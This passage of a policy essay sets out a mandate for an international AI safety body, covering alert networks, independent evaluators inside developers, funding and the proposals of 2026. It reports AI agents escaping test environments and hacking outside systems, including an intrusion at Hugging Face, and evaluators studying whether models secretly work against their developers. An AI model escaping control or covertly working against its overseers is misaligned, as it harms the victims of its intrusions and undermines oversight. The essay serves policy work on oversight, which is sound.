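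A network of national teams would avoid the cost of a new institution and use people who already know each other. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams has connected such teams since 1990 and has hundreds of members, but they exchange information voluntarily and nobody can declare an emergency for all of them. Most of the poorest countries would have no team to connect. Politics can also divide a technical network. The Forum suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export rules, and its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine.

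The bilateral line would connect the two governments with power over nearly all frontier developers, and it needs only their consent. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. But the line would not help a country in Australia's position, which needs to hear about an American agent in its own computers. It could also fail when the two governments most need it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

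The best arrangement is a network of national teams with a small centre that can issue notices and warnings. The centre should be ready to work with the US–China line but not depend on it. Everyone else gets better warnings if Washington and Beijing share what they learn, but even if they do not, the centre can collect reports from victims, ask developers to search their records and warn its other members. Governments could give the centre the power to declare a public emergency later, once they have seen how accurate its warnings are.

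Governments should rehearse these procedures before they are needed. They could start by replaying the events of July 2026, giving each participant only the information that its real counterpart had on each day. If the player in Hugging Face's position cannot find out by the evening of 16 July whose agents were responsible, the procedures need more work.

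## Advocacy, coordination and capacity building beside the core functions

A body that assesses AI, sets standards and raises alarms will soon be asked to help with coordination and capacity building too. For example, someone has to invite governments to an emergency rehearsal, and many of the poorest countries would have no team to send.

- Advocacy means campaigning for a particular policy. Hausenloy and Dennis, for example, wanted an international regime that would advocate a fair distribution of AI's benefits. The head of a safety body might tour capitals urging governments to halt the open release of frontier models.
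- Coordination means getting governments and organisations to act together. It can be practical, such as deciding which institute tests which model, or political, such as hosting talks on the test score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.
- Capacity building means giving countries money, training or equipment, such as a shared computing centre where Caribbean engineers can test models in local Creoles.

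If the mandate does not specify which of advocacy, coordination and capacity building the body should do, members and donors will probably add them one at a time, as they did at the WHO.

### Why an assessor might stay out of politics

If the body campaigned against open release and then reported that an openly released Chinese model can write attacks on hospital software, the developer would reply that the finding suits the campaign. A government without its own testers could not tell whether the campaign had influenced the finding, so the body could fail to convince it even if the test was flawless.

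Hosting negotiations creates a different problem, because staff who need governments to keep talking have a reason to soften findings that would annoy those governments. In *Split WHO in two*, Hoffman and Røttingen (2014) argued that the WHO tries to be both the leading authority on public health and the place where governments negotiate about it, and is mediocre at both. They proposed dividing it so that technical units would report to a Technical Board, political units to a Political Board, and both boards to the World Health Assembly. In an AI body divided this way, the people measuring a model's hacking ability would not report to the people trying to keep the United States and China negotiating.

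Political pressure can lead an international body to drop contentious research. The WHO used to estimate the global burden of disease, meaning how much death and disability each disease causes. Clift (2014), in *What's the World Health Organization For?*, reports that the WHO found this work too contentious to continue after Gro Harlem Brundtland left as Director-General in 2003. An institute funded mainly by the Gates Foundation does it now. An AI body might come under similar pressure to stop publishing a table of how often each country's models break out of test environments.

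Clift nevertheless doubted that a split would help. Governments dislike unwelcome facts about themselves whether or not the organisation that publishes them also hosts negotiations, and under the proposal both halves would still answer to the same governments. Laws can protect national agencies from ministers, but international agencies have no equivalent protection. Clift preferred to keep one organisation with two deputy heads, one for governance and management and one for technical work. The technical deputy would also be chief scientist. He also suggested limiting the Director-General to a single seven-year term, which would remove the pressure of seeking re-election.

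These changes are cheaper than a split but easier to undo. The WHO created a science division in 2019, and by April 2026 Shenglan Tang and Michael Merson's *Transforming WHO* was calling for the division to be re-established. An AI body's founders should therefore write the chief scientist's independence into the mandate, including the right to publish without the head's approval.

A voting rule can also protect findings. A former OECD chief of staff, writing in IPS Journal, describes how countries review each other under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention. A technical body drafts each country's assessment, and the members approve it by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot block it alone. An AI body could use this rule for its audits of national institutes, though a country could still block an audit's findings if an ally also objected.

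### How wider roles take over a budget

A broad mandate can also leave too little money and attention for the core functions. In the 1970s the World Health Assembly, in which every state has one vote, demanded that 60% of the WHO's regular budget go to technical assistance. Clift calculated that countries outside the high-income group paid about $115 million in dues for 2012–13, while the WHO spent $2.7 billion on its regional and country offices. Nigeria paid $725,000 and had a country office that cost about $72 million. Some of that money also protected other countries, because polio was still spreading in Nigeria, but a government whose country gets far more than it pays has little reason to vote for a smaller organisation.

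The same thing could happen to an AI body much faster. If its core functions cost $100 million a year and donors gave it a $3 billion fund to spend over five years, the fund would account for $600 million of a $700 million annual budget. The head would spend much of the week on grants, and a government annoyed by one of the body's warnings could threaten to withhold its next payment to the fund.

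### The climate panel's rule

The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, may describe what would follow from a policy choice, but may not tell governments which choice to make. The UN Panel on AI works under a similar rule. Climate negotiations take place in a separate forum, the UN climate convention.

In 2015 governments negotiating the Paris Agreement asked the IPCC to report on 1.5°C of global warming. Its report, published in October 2018, found that keeping warming near that level would require cutting net carbon dioxide emissions to about 45% below 2010 levels by 2030 and to zero around 2050. The IPCC did not tell anyone to make these cuts. Campaigners took up the figures, and in June 2019 Britain put a 2050 net-zero target into law. At the climate talks in December 2018, however, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. Global emissions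 were higher in 2024 than in 2018.

An AI assessor could write in the same conditional form. It could say that an agent with certain abilities will probably escape a test environment without certain protections, and let governments decide whether to require those protections. The rule also covers what an assessment body's leaders say in public. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a group of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC and warned that straying into advocacy could only hurt its credibility.

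However, the climate rule suits assessments better than alarms. A duty officer who sees an AI agent attacking power stations has to tell operators to disconnect the affected machines, which is a prescription. The mandate should therefore apply the rule only to assessments and let the alert unit request actions from a short list that members have approved in advance.

### What happens to findings without an advocate

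The history of tobacco control is a good argument for letting a body that assesses risks also campaign. Researchers had strong evidence in the 1950s that smoking was deadly, and the US Surgeon General's report set it out in 1964. The World Health Assembly passed its first, tentative resolution on smoking in 1970. Little changed at the WHO until 1998, when Brundtland set up a special programme and pushed for a treaty, which states adopted in 2003. Clift asks how many lives a more determined WHO might have saved.

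The case for advocacy is weaker for AI than for tobacco, because scientists agree much less about the risks of AI than they did about those of smoking by 1998. A body that campaigned now for one remedy might have to reverse its position in two years. The tobacco case also gives some support to separation, since the WHO had to accommodate governments with commercial interests in smoking.

The People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, objects to pressure on the WHO to retreat to technical work, because the WHO would then neglect the political and economic causes of ill health. The same objection would apply to an AI body that measured how well AI agents hack but never discussed why companies release them so quickly. Such a body could study the effects of commercial competition without campaigning against it, but governments might find even that too political.

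A separate organisation could do the campaigning instead. According to Think Global Health, the independent panel that reviewed the response to COVID-19 wanted a Global Health Threats Council, outside the WHO, to keep pandemics on the political agenda. Governments never created it, and they might not create a council for AI safety advocacy either.

### What poorer countries want from an AI body

Before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the UN received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most others put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Many governments will therefore judge a safety body partly by the practical help it offers.

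Guterres has proposed a global fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. In February he set a $3 billion target, which he called less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*. The comparison holds only for the very largest companies. Nine months later the hosts of the Bridgetown summit were seeking about the same amount in initial pledges, but their declaration named no donors, as Berliner Zeitung reported.

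If $3 billion were shared equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, each would get about $22 million. That would pay for useful training but not much computing, particularly as the equipment needs replacing every few years. It makes more sense for neighbouring countries to share pools of AI chips, as the summit's participants proposed, according to Xinhua. Ten countries that combined their shares would have about $220 million.

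The UN also supports a network for cooperation on AI capacity, which had 27 centres of excellence in five regions by November, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). Whether these centres can test models matters more than how many there are. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN Panel, told the summit that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean Creoles. Local centres could check whether safeguards fail in those languages too. This would help everyone, because a criminal anywhere can type a request in a language that a model's developer hardly tested.

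Mia Mottley, the Prime Minister of Barbados, made two demands that money would not meet. She wants AI companies to pay if their agents hack a bank in Barbados, and she wants buyers to have the right to switch off the products they have bought. Barbados is too small a customer to insist on these terms by itself, but an international body could draft standard contract terms for dozens of governments to use together. The right to switch off a product would only cover products a government had bought, so it would not have helped Australia, where the intruder was an agent in an OpenAI test.

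In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) criticise the UN for assuming that more access to AI is always desirable, without asking who profits or whether AI projects work. A country that buys AI for its hospitals without being able to test it may be worse off than one that waits. Any fund should therefore pay for the ability to evaluate and reject AI systems as well as for access to them.

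Other organisations already raise money for general AI development. Whitehead reported in October that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme were starting their joint initiative in five countries (*AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*, 2026). A safety body would add little by competing with development banks, which know how to manage loans and construction projects.

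### The UN's first year of separate science and politics

The UN already assigns assessment to the Panel and discussion to the separate Global Dialogue. In the first year, no government edited anything the Panel published. Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

Its political results were modest. The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September, two months after the meeting. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw agreement emerging in four areas:

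- AI holds great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Countries differ widely in computing power, data and skills, and closing the gap needs sustained investment.
- Governments and companies must respect human rights, and protect children in particular, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

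None of the four is a shared position on testing, capability thresholds or incident reports, although the General Assembly listed safe AI first among the Dialogue's topics. Countries disagree even within the third area. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compared the official statements and found that the European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, while the statement from the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. The article concluded that universal access to AI was the theme most likely to produce commitments.

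The first co-chairs did not have to negotiate anything, so it would be unfair to call this a failure. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that the Dialogue gets its legitimacy from including every country, which also makes agreement harder. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) had predicted trouble over money, US–China rivalry and the lack of enforcement. The Panel has since relied on voluntary donors, and Aneja and Gupta saw the United States' absence from Geneva as an important political signal.

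The separation between scientists and diplomats may also have gone too far. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, who led the Dialogue's discussions on safe AI, say the two groups work separately, with no structured way to talk to each other. They want a formal channel from the Panel into the negotiations before May 2027, and a trust fund, like the climate panel's, to help poorer participants attend.

The climate negotiators' question about 1.5°C suggests how such a channel could work. The Dialogue's co-chairs would send the Panel a few written questions, such as which test results would have warned of the July attack. The Panel would have 90 days to answer and would choose its own evidence and wording. The diplomats would then have to explain in their summary what they had done with the answer. A narrow question about AI needs a much shorter reply than the climate panel's report, which took almost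 three years and had to review thousands of studies.

### Many bodies and nobody in charge

Several years ago, the economist Mariana Mazzucato and a former OECD official who contributes to IPS Journal asked who would be in charge if something went wrong with AI. The former official thinks the question is still open, even after the Security Council's meeting in September, where many members said the Council should not encroach on other UN agencies that deal with AI. Each agency can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, none will act.

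Other writers think having many bodies is a strength. Brookings' *Should the UN govern global AI?* argued that existing efforts should continue in parallel, without a single governing body in the foreseeable future. Kerry (2024), in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, wanted the UN to concentrate on access and capacity building and leave the rest to more agile networks. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, argued that AI causes problems too varied for one global agency to handle well.

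These arguments are convincing for research and discussion, where a second team may notice what the first one missed, but much less so for raising alarms. In July 2026, for example, nobody had the job of asking every frontier developer whether its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Founders can fix this without merging the existing bodies by naming one lead organisation for each task and stating what the others must do when it asks for help.

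Responsibility is also unclear inside governments. According to the IPS Journal article, the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banking supervision, works partly because its members do much the same job in their own countries. Governments have no common type of office for AI, so one country might send a diplomat to a meeting about AI agents while another sends an engineer. Each member of an AI safety body should name one national office that can answer for the whole government.

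### Where each role belongs

The table gives a suggested place for each role and the main objection to each alternative. It splits coordination into practical and political parts, and capacity building into safety training and general access to AI, because the two parts of each role belong in different places.

| Role | Against placing it inside | Against placing it inside with a separate budget and leadership | Against placing it outside | Suggested place |
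|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning for new policies | Developers and governments may distrust the findings | Campaigns and findings still carry the same name | Findings may have no champion | Outside |
| Hosting negotiations | Staff may soften findings to keep governments talking | Both teams still answer to the same governments | Diplomats may not hear from scientists | Outside |
| Practical coordination | Takes specialists away from testing | Slows down urgent decisions | Another office has to ask for information the body already holds | Inside |
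| Safety training and testing | Donors' projects may crowd out core work | Adds a second management team | Training may not match the body's standards | Inside, separate |
| General access to AI | The fund would dwarf the body | The head would still be drawn into disputes over grants | Poorer countries have less reason to join | Outside |

The ban on campaigning should cover only policies that governments have not yet accepted. If members have promised to report incidents within three days, the body should say publicly which of them are late. It should not campaign to shorten the deadline to one day, though it may publish evidence of the harm caused by the longer deadline. The mandate could make findings harder to ignore by requiring every member government to reply to serious ones within 60 days. Some replies would be empty, but journalists and campaigners could at least quote them.

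The Global Dialogue is the obvious host for broad negotiations because every country can take part. But it is a poor place to agree quickly on a capability threshold, and the states where the main developers are based may prefer a smaller meeting. The body should therefore answer technical questions from either forum on the same terms.

The people who read incident reports and run the alert desk should also handle practical coordination. To keep this from taking up too much of their time, the body can limit it to tasks that directly support a core function, such as dividing up tests or keeping emergency contacts current.

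Clift advised the WHO to give countries technical help that supports its work for all countries, and to leave other projects to governments and aid agencies. The same test is useful for AI safety training. By that test, an AI body should train a national contact point to handle an alarm, or pay a regional centre to test models in local languages, but it should not build a chatbot for a ministry of agriculture. Capacity building needs its own director and budget, and the mandate should forbid the body from moving money out of the alert desk to pay for it.

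A separate fund, run by people with experience of development finance, should handle general access to AI. Poorer countries could reasonably suspect that the fund would never be set up once they had joined the safety body. The founders should therefore open both at the same time, give poorer countries seats on both boards, and pay for their safety training from membership dues so that they receive something even if the $3 billion does not arrive.

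## What fast development by private companies changes in the mandate

Many of the arrangements suggested so far, such as 24-hour contact points and an alarm with several levels, come from public health. Robinson, a former President of Ireland, and Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, made the general case for such borrowing in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026). They pointed out that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. But AI systems, unlike new viruses, are owned by companies that compete to improve them, so an AI mandate needs some clauses that the rules for disease do not contain.

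### How AI resembles an infectious disease, and how it differs

An AI agent that escapes its developer's control can cross a border even faster than a virus, because it needs only a network connection. The late responses to Ebola in 2014 and to OpenAI's agents in 2026 showed that delay is harmful in both cases. One country's weak defenses can also endanger others. An outbreak grows where clinics lack the right test, and an agent can use a badly protected server in one country to attack computers elsewhere.

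| | Infectious disease | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the information | Clinics, laboratories and governments, often in several countries | Mostly the developer |
| How fast the danger changes | Experts review the influenza vaccine twice a year | Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026 |
| Do people make it on purpose? | Rarely | Always |
| How many actors control it | Nobody controls an outbreak | A few companies, under two main host states |
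| What secrecy gains | A few weeks without travel bans | A lead over rivals for as long as the secret lasts |

The biggest change to the mandate comes from who holds the information. A foreign hospital can test a sick traveller, but no outsider can examine a model that has never left the company. The dates in the table became public only because Anthropic let METR study its internal data, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported. METR is the non-profit evaluator that also investigated the Hugging Face attack. Its team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks there and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March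 2024 to October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration in AI research. The blogger thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had stayed the same apart from one jump. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same document, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research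 group says*. A government with only the public version could not have known this.

METR's readers now have a similar problem, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, as they disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that explaining the speedup would show rivals how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern is reasonable, since publishing a better training method helps everyone who wants to build a stronger model. The same concern rarely arises with disease, because a virus's published genome mostly helps people who want to stop the virus.

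The redactions matter more because the public evidence is ambiguous. METR found that Anthropic's scores on one capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outside researchers cannot tell which explanation is right without the internal data.

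### The arithmetic of delay

A common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Researchers measure the length by how long the task takes a skilled person. Recent estimates suggest that the horizon doubles about every four months, or grows eightfold in a year. At that rate, it would grow 512-fold during a three-year standards process. If the drafters started when models could do one-hour tasks, they would finish when models could do 512-hour tasks, which is almost 13 weeks of full-time work.

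The general formula is 2^(delay / doubling time). The table applies it to delays described earlier and to slower rates of progress. A doubling time of seven months is close to METR's long-run average for 2019 to 2025.

| Delay | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 days (OpenAI's notice to Australia) | 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
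| 5 months (the institutes' first testing guidance) | 2.4 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 2 years (an average civil aviation standard) | 64 times | 11 times | 4 times |
| 3 years (a typical ISO standard) | 512 times | 35 times | 8 times |

All these figures are extrapolations, and the largest go far beyond anything measured so far. METR calls its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. Most of its tasks involve software, where success is easy to check, and only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A model that succeeds half the time also still needs supervision. METR publishes a second horizon for 80% success, which is always much shorter. A 512-fold increase in task length also does not make a model 512 times as dangerous.

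The trend could slow if money or chips ran short, or it could speed up. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck at Anthropic. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same formula would give a 262,144-fold increase in three years, which mostly shows that three-year extrapolations are unreliable.

The arithmetic is more useful for setting deadlines. Even if the length of task that models can handle doubled only once a year, it would be eight times as long by the end of a three-year process. At the current rate, a body has about four months to revise its tests if it wants them to be no more than one doubling out of date. The institutes' network took five months over its first guidance, so this target is ambitious but not unreasonable.

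### Four ways to bind a company

Treaties bind states, so they usually impose duties on companies only through national law. This works fairly well for disease because most health ministries can order hospitals to report cases. The United States has no federal law that specifically lets the government order companies to report AI incidents, so a treaty could oblige it to share information that it has no clear right to demand.

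| Route | Does it cover unreleased models? | Can it compel a developer? | Who can end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties through host states | Yes, if the law includes them | Yes | The host state |
| Direct agreements with developers | Yes, if the developer agrees | Only within the contract | The developer or the host state |
| Conditions on market access | Only as a condition of selling other models | Indirectly, through lost sales | The importing countries |
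| Evaluators inside companies | Yes | No | The developer |

Only duties imposed through host states have the full force of law. The two main host states would pass laws requiring developers to test, report and admit evaluators, and would answer to the body if a company refused. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also describes a licensing system in which companies that rent out computing power would serve only certified developers from participating countries. But METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so a law triggered only by large training runs could miss an important change.

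The difficulty is getting the United States and China to agree. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, pointed out in July 2026 that nuclear inspections also looked politically impossible in 1953, four years before the IAEA began work. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because the length of tasks that models can do would grow about 4,000-fold in four years if it doubled every four months.

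Direct agreements can start sooner. Britain's and America's institutes already test models under voluntary agreements, and Accascina wants developers to offer the same terms to a small UN evaluation unit. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which the models reason before answering. This suggests that competing developers are willing to give access to the same outside evaluator. However, no Chinese developer took part, and a company that can cancel an agreement can pressure the evaluators without openly threatening them.

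Countries without a frontier developer can set conditions on access to their markets. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members require pre-release testing and independent audits for access to their combined markets, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They would not need permission from Washington or Beijing. But a government that shuts out the best models also denies them to its own companies and its hospitals' security staff, and the developer may wait for it to give in. Ordinary rules for products on sale would also not cover internal tests, where both of 2026's best-known intrusions, at Hugging Face and Medicare, began.

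The routes work better together. A developer could sign an access agreement with the international body, and governments could promise to buy only from developers that had signed. Losing government contracts would hurt a company less than losing a whole market, but the threat would be more believable because governments would lose less by carrying it out. Host states could later turn the agreement into law.

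### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The White House accord that followed also promised independent evaluation but did not specify how it should be done.

As of 5 October, the negotiations were difficult, and Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval rights over whole reports. Ten days later Anthropic announced much better terms for METR, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes along with the lower tiers of access for newer partners.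 OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, which the blogger thezvi reviewed in detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator and developer | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff assess risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; Anthropic can redact but not veto |
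| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| Faculty (owned by Accenture) at Anthropic | Simulate attacks and test safeguards | Restricted access and publication rights at first |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff study whether models could secretly work against their developer | Four months; cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |
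| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run by trial and reward | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Check the quality of OpenAI's own safety tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Examine models' inner workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's pledge. thezvi notes that the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, can speak only to certain people and will not check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Even so, two of the projects examine the kind of hidden misbehaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's terms for METR are closer to what an international body would need, because METR can say publicly that a redaction is excessive.

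Better access does not fix understaffing or weak tests. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to know whether results apply outside the test settings.

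Even a few evaluators can find something important if they choose their own questions. METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration, which McCandlish described as separate from the embedded programme, needed fewer than three full-time people. An international body should therefore treat embedded evaluators as investigators of particular concerns, and should not cite their presence as proof that a company is safe.

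### Who pays the evaluators, and where they work next

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sensibly says that its evaluators should neither hold equity in the developer nor depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the first phase of Faculty's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that evaluators objected to such ties in an open letter. Anthropic thinks the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay evaluators.

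METR takes no payment from developers, but it accepts free use of their models. In August METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so donations can support a serious evaluator, at least for now. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still questions its independence because METR and Anthropic come from the same AI safety movement. Developers can also buy small evaluators. According to a news report cited by thezvi, OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire refused.

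Evaluators may find it harder to stop depending on developers for access than for money. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, they expected to spend two days at OpenAI. They needed six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Reuters reported that they stood by their findings but had worried while writing that, if they were too harsh, developers might not invite evaluators in after the next serious incident. An investigator with a legal right of access would not have that worry.

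The mandate should require developers to pay a levy, as influenza vaccine manufacturers do for the network they use. The body, rather than the developer, would then choose and pay the evaluators. One objection is that a body funded by a levy has an interest in the industry's growth. Fixing the total levy each year and dividing it among developers by size would weaken that interest, because the body's budget would not rise as the industry grew.

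Staff exchange needs rules too, since most people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or may want to. The rules could bar evaluators from holding shares in AI companies, keep them off cases involving a former employer for two years, and make them wait a year before joining a company they had examined. The waiting period would put off some good candidates, so the body would have to pay evaluators during it.

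Company employees also need protection when they talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, colleagues who saw the dismissals may say less to the next evaluator. Access agreements should therefore state in advance what employees may discuss, and allow private interviews.

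### When a host state withholds a model

A developer's consent means little if its government overrules it. Accascina describes how the US government suspended Anthropic's most capable model under export controls in mid-2026, which took it offline for everyone. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let about a hundred American institutions use the model. That autumn, Washington also withheld new models from Britain's institute before reversing the decision.

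The mandate could require a host state that blocks access to notify the body within 48 hours, explain the reason in confidence and renew the block every 90 days. While the block lasted, the state would let approved testers from other member states examine the model on its territory. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests going further, with neutral data centres that rival governments build and guard together.

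A host state will object that some models are too dangerous to show to foreigners. If a model can break into power stations, every additional tester adds a risk of leaks, and no government will readily give up control over a strategic technology. The clause allows the host state to refuse. If it does, the body should publish that it has not tested the model, so that other governments do not mistake silence for approval.

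### Drafting the remaining clauses

Because people build AI models on purpose, outsiders can examine one before it does any harm, which is impossible with a new virus. Most proposals set the deadline for access at public release. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before then, and the Hugging Face attack confirmed this. The body's evaluators should get access before a developer lets a new model run unsupervised inside the company. Developers would object to the delay and to the risk of theft. They could point to METR itself, where attackers in 2026 stole an access key, although only for public models, and probed its systems. Evaluators should therefore work on the developer's machines and have a fixed period, perhaps ten days, after which the developer could go ahead.

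Because companies develop AI so quickly, governments should delegate technical updates to a committee of experts. Governments would decide which dangers the body covers and how much risk is acceptable, while the committee could change the tests, the test harnesses and the computing thresholds. Its changes would take effect after 30 days unless a third of the members objected. Thresholds go out of date particularly fast. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold set to capture only today's largest models would be about 64 times too low in three years. Legislators may object that experts would be changing companies' duties without a vote. The committee should therefore have to publish an estimate of how many existing models each change would affect, and refer the largest changes to governments.

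The mandate should be reviewed on a fixed schedule, perhaps every two years, because nobody can predict which functions will matter most by the next review. But each review gives hostile governments a chance to weaken the body, as the UN Panel may find in 2027. The existing mandate should therefore continue automatically unless members agree to change it.

With so few developers, the body can deal with each of them directly. A protocol for companies could accompany the treaty, and developers would accept its duties by signing it. Some governments will dislike treating companies almost like states, and the companies will use their importance to bargain for weaker terms. Companies should therefore be able to comment but not vote. The protocol should define a developer by what its models can do, because a list of names would leave out newcomers.

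The mandate needs a clause on secrecy because redactions will continue under any agreement. A small panel of approved reviewers from several member states could read the withheld evidence and report only whether it supports the published conclusion. In METR's case, such a panel could have told governments whether the redacted data made a doubling of Anthropic's pace look more likely or less likely. Developers can fairly object that even a short conclusion helps rivals by revealing that a faster method exists and is worth looking for. But governments cannot set a deadline for anything in the mandate without some idea of how fast the technology is moving.

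## Judging the mandates proposed in 2026

Governments, companies and researchers proposed several international arrangements for frontier AI in 2026, most of them between September and November. Many use the same words, such as "evaluation" and "oversight", for very different commitments. A drafter can compare the proposals by asking which of the four core functions each one includes, what powers it gives and over whom, who backs it, and what it leaves undefined.

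### The Call for Control

On 21 September, Finland's President, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's Prime Minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It makes three requests.

- Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, and should give qualified independent evaluators enough access.
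- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The third request comes closer to a mandate for a new body than anything else a group of governments backed in 2026. Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison overstates what the text asks for, because the IAEA sends inspectors, while a body could "enable" verification just by publishing a method. The leaders have so far agreed only to explore the idea. The Call is not binding, creates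 no agency and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out.

Another gap in the Call is that it would convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold, but not after an incident. The attack on Hugging Face would therefore have led to a meeting only if someone had already shown that the model was above the threshold.

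Twenty-two leaders, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, signed the Call at its launch, and Guterres welcomed it the same day. The countries included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain or France. The Call is open to others, but support seems to have grown little in the first month. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) still counted 20 countries and the EU, while IPS Journal counted more than 20 countries besides Finland and Norway.

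The Berlin group AlgorithmWatch thinks the whole approach is a distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told cash.ch (*Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*) that politicians are losing control of companies, not of a technology. He said a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking, and by threatening executives with prison. He is right that enforcement would be quicker where a law applies. But European or American prosecutors would not pass a warning to a hospital in Kenya, so an international alert desk would still be needed.

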